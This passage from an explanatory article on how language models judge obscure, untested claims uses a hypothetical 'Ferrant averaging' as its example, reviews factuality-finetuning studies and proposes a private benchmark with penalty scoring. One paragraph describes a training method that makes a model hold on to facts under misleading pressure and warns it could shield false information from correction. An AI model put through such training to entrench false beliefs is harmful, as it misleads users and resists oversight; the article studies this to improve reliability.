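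The score would probably not expose an unsupported claim, though. The inventor's pages are consistent about which copies of the weights to average, who proposed the method and how much it saves. A model that had learned all of this would answer related questions consistently, and it would score high if the answer key came from the same pages. A model that had learned only a little would score low, but it would also score low on a sound method that was equally obscure. Xu and colleagues warn that favouring high scores could marginalise specialised knowledge.

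Other related questions might work better, though nobody has tried them. If Ferrant averaging halved the cost of training, large developers would have a strong reason to use it, so researchers could ask which published models were trained with it. They could also ask who has repeated the experiment. The inventor's pages wouldn't supply good answers, so a model that believed the claim would have to make something up, contradict itself or say that it had no examples.

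Xu and colleagues also trained a model to hold on to new facts, using 100 that the original model had got wrong. As in the finetuning that reduced repetition bias, a "student" learned to match a fixed "teacher", this time when related or irrelevant text came before the question. After this training, the model's accuracy under misleading pressure averaged 60.6 percent, compared with 30.9 and 33.4 percent for two ordinary ways of teaching it the same facts. They warn that someone could use the method to protect false information from correction. A developer could also do this by accident by including Ferrant averaging among the facts.

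### Training on what a model already believes

Another approach uses a model's internal signals of what is true. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) addresses the concern that training a model on correct but unfamiliar facts may teach it to make statements it has no basis for. It compares such training with training on the model's own writing, using three models of about 7 billion parameters each and three kinds of text: biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms.

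Each model wrote ten texts about every subject. The researchers split these into single claims and kept only those that the model appeared to represent as true, according to a probe of its internal activity. Another model joined the remaining claims into new texts. If no claims remained, the researchers used a refusal instead, such as an apology for not knowing much about the person. They then finetuned the original model on these texts and refusals.

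The table shows the percentage of claims in new biographies that the subject's Wikipedia article supported.

| Training text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Own writing, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Own writing, filtered by the probe | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

The models did best after training on claims they already seemed to believe, even though some of those claims were false. They improved on the models without further training partly by writing less. Mistral's biographies shrank from about 63 claims to about 10, and it refused 29 percent of requests instead of 1 percent. The three kinds of finetuning used texts of similar length, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing them with no finetuning.

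For an obscure method, the effect would depend on what the model had already learned. If it had learned almost nothing about Ferrant averaging and was making up details, the probe might classify them all as false, and the model would learn to answer that it doesn't know. If it had absorbed the inventor's claim, the probe might classify the claim as true, and the finetuning would reinforce it. Slocum and colleagues' probe failed in this second way on the false facts that no text contradicted.

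The measure of truth has a similar weakness. The researchers labelled the probe's training claims by comparing them with Wikipedia articles, and judged the final answers the same way. If the inventor's sentence had survived in an article, his claim would count as supported.

A third method corrects a model's beliefs directly. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue that common facts crowd out rare ones. If the training text mentions Brand A's red shoes 1,000 times as often as Brand B's blue ones, a model may answer "red" for both. They collect a partly trained model's most likely wrong answers and train the model to prefer the right answer to those. On a set of questions that includes many little-known subjects, this raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 16.3 to 48.6 percent. The method works only when someone already knows the right answer, and nobody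 does for Ferrant averaging.

### What a well-judged answer contains

A good answer about Ferrant averaging has to avoid both inflating the claim and dismissing it.

| Question | What the evidence supports | Too generous | Too harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | One person has described a method with this name | It is an established technique | There is no such method |
| Is the claim correct? | The inventor reports the saving, and nobody else has tested it | It halves the compute | It does not work |
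| Is it important? | There is no sign that other researchers use it | Developers use it to cut costs | It could never be useful |
| Who are the sources? | Thirteen pages, all derived from the inventor | Many sources report the saving | Nothing has been written about it |

A chatbot that had searched the web could say: "Ferrant averaging is one person's proposal for averaging saved copies of a model's weights. Its inventor reports that it halves training compute. I found several pages about it, all apparently from him, but no independent test or sign that others use it. Averaging weights is an established idea, but that doesn't confirm this saving."

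Without search, the chatbot could say that it doesn't know of any independent tests, but it shouldn't say that there are none, because someone may have published one after its training data ended. If it knows only the method's name, it should say so instead of describing the method.

The chatbot could also compare the claim with similar ones. Wen and colleagues found that optimizers advertised as twice as fast as AdamW fell well short of that against a properly tuned AdamW. Weight averaging isn't an optimizer, but their result is still a good reason to expect that a careful test of the inventor's claim would find a smaller saving. Learning how often similar claims have survived testing is probably the most realistic way for a model to become properly unsure about an untested one.

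The right answer also depends on how the question is worded. If a user asks why Ferrant averaging halves the compute, the chatbot should first point out that only the inventor has reported this. If a user asks for ways to reduce training costs, it should recommend tested methods and mention Ferrant averaging only as an experiment, if at all.

### How to test for inflated standing

No known benchmark scores all four parts of an answer about an obscure method: whether it exists, who has tested it, who uses it and how many independent sources there are. To build one, researchers could start with several hundred obscure technical claims, trace every page about each one back to its origin, and record those four facts. They would also need to include well-established methods and made-up names, so that a model couldn't do well by treating every method as obscure or every name as real.

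Kalai and colleagues' penalty would fit this test. At a confidence threshold of 75 percent, each part of an answer could earn 1 point if it is right, 0 if the model leaves it out or admits that it doesn't know, and −3 if it is wrong. If the model is asked whether an untested claim is correct, the right answer is that nobody has tested it independently.

| Answer about Ferrant averaging | Existence | Correctness | Importance | Sources | Total |
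|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It halves the compute and is widely used | 1 | −3 | −3 | 0 | −5 |
| It exists but does not work | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| I don't know this method | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One person proposed it, and nobody else has tested or used it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A model that gave the last answer about every method would score 4 on claims like this one. On an established method such as AdamW it would score −8, because only the part about the method's existence would be right. If half the questions were about established methods, it would average −2, which is worse than admitting ignorance every time.

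These scores would show whether a model describes the evidence accurately, but not whether its confidence is right. To test its confidence, researchers would need claims that had only one source when the model's training data ended and that someone else tested later. They could ask the model, with search switched off, how likely each claim was to hold up. Suppose one claim in 20 held up. A model that gave every claim a 95 percent chance would have a Brier score of 0.86, one that always gave 50 percent would score 0.25, and one that always gave 5 percent would score about 0.05.

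The obscure claims that have been tested wouldn't be a typical sample, because specialists usually test the methods that look promising. A model that learned how confident to be from that sample would probably be too confident about untested claims. Researchers could correct for this by picking claims at random and paying to test them, though that would be expensive for claims about training methods.

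The questions would also have to stay private. A public list that described Ferrant averaging as untested would be a new, independent page about it, and later models could train on that page. They would then pass the test by remembering the list, without learning to judge any other obscure claim.
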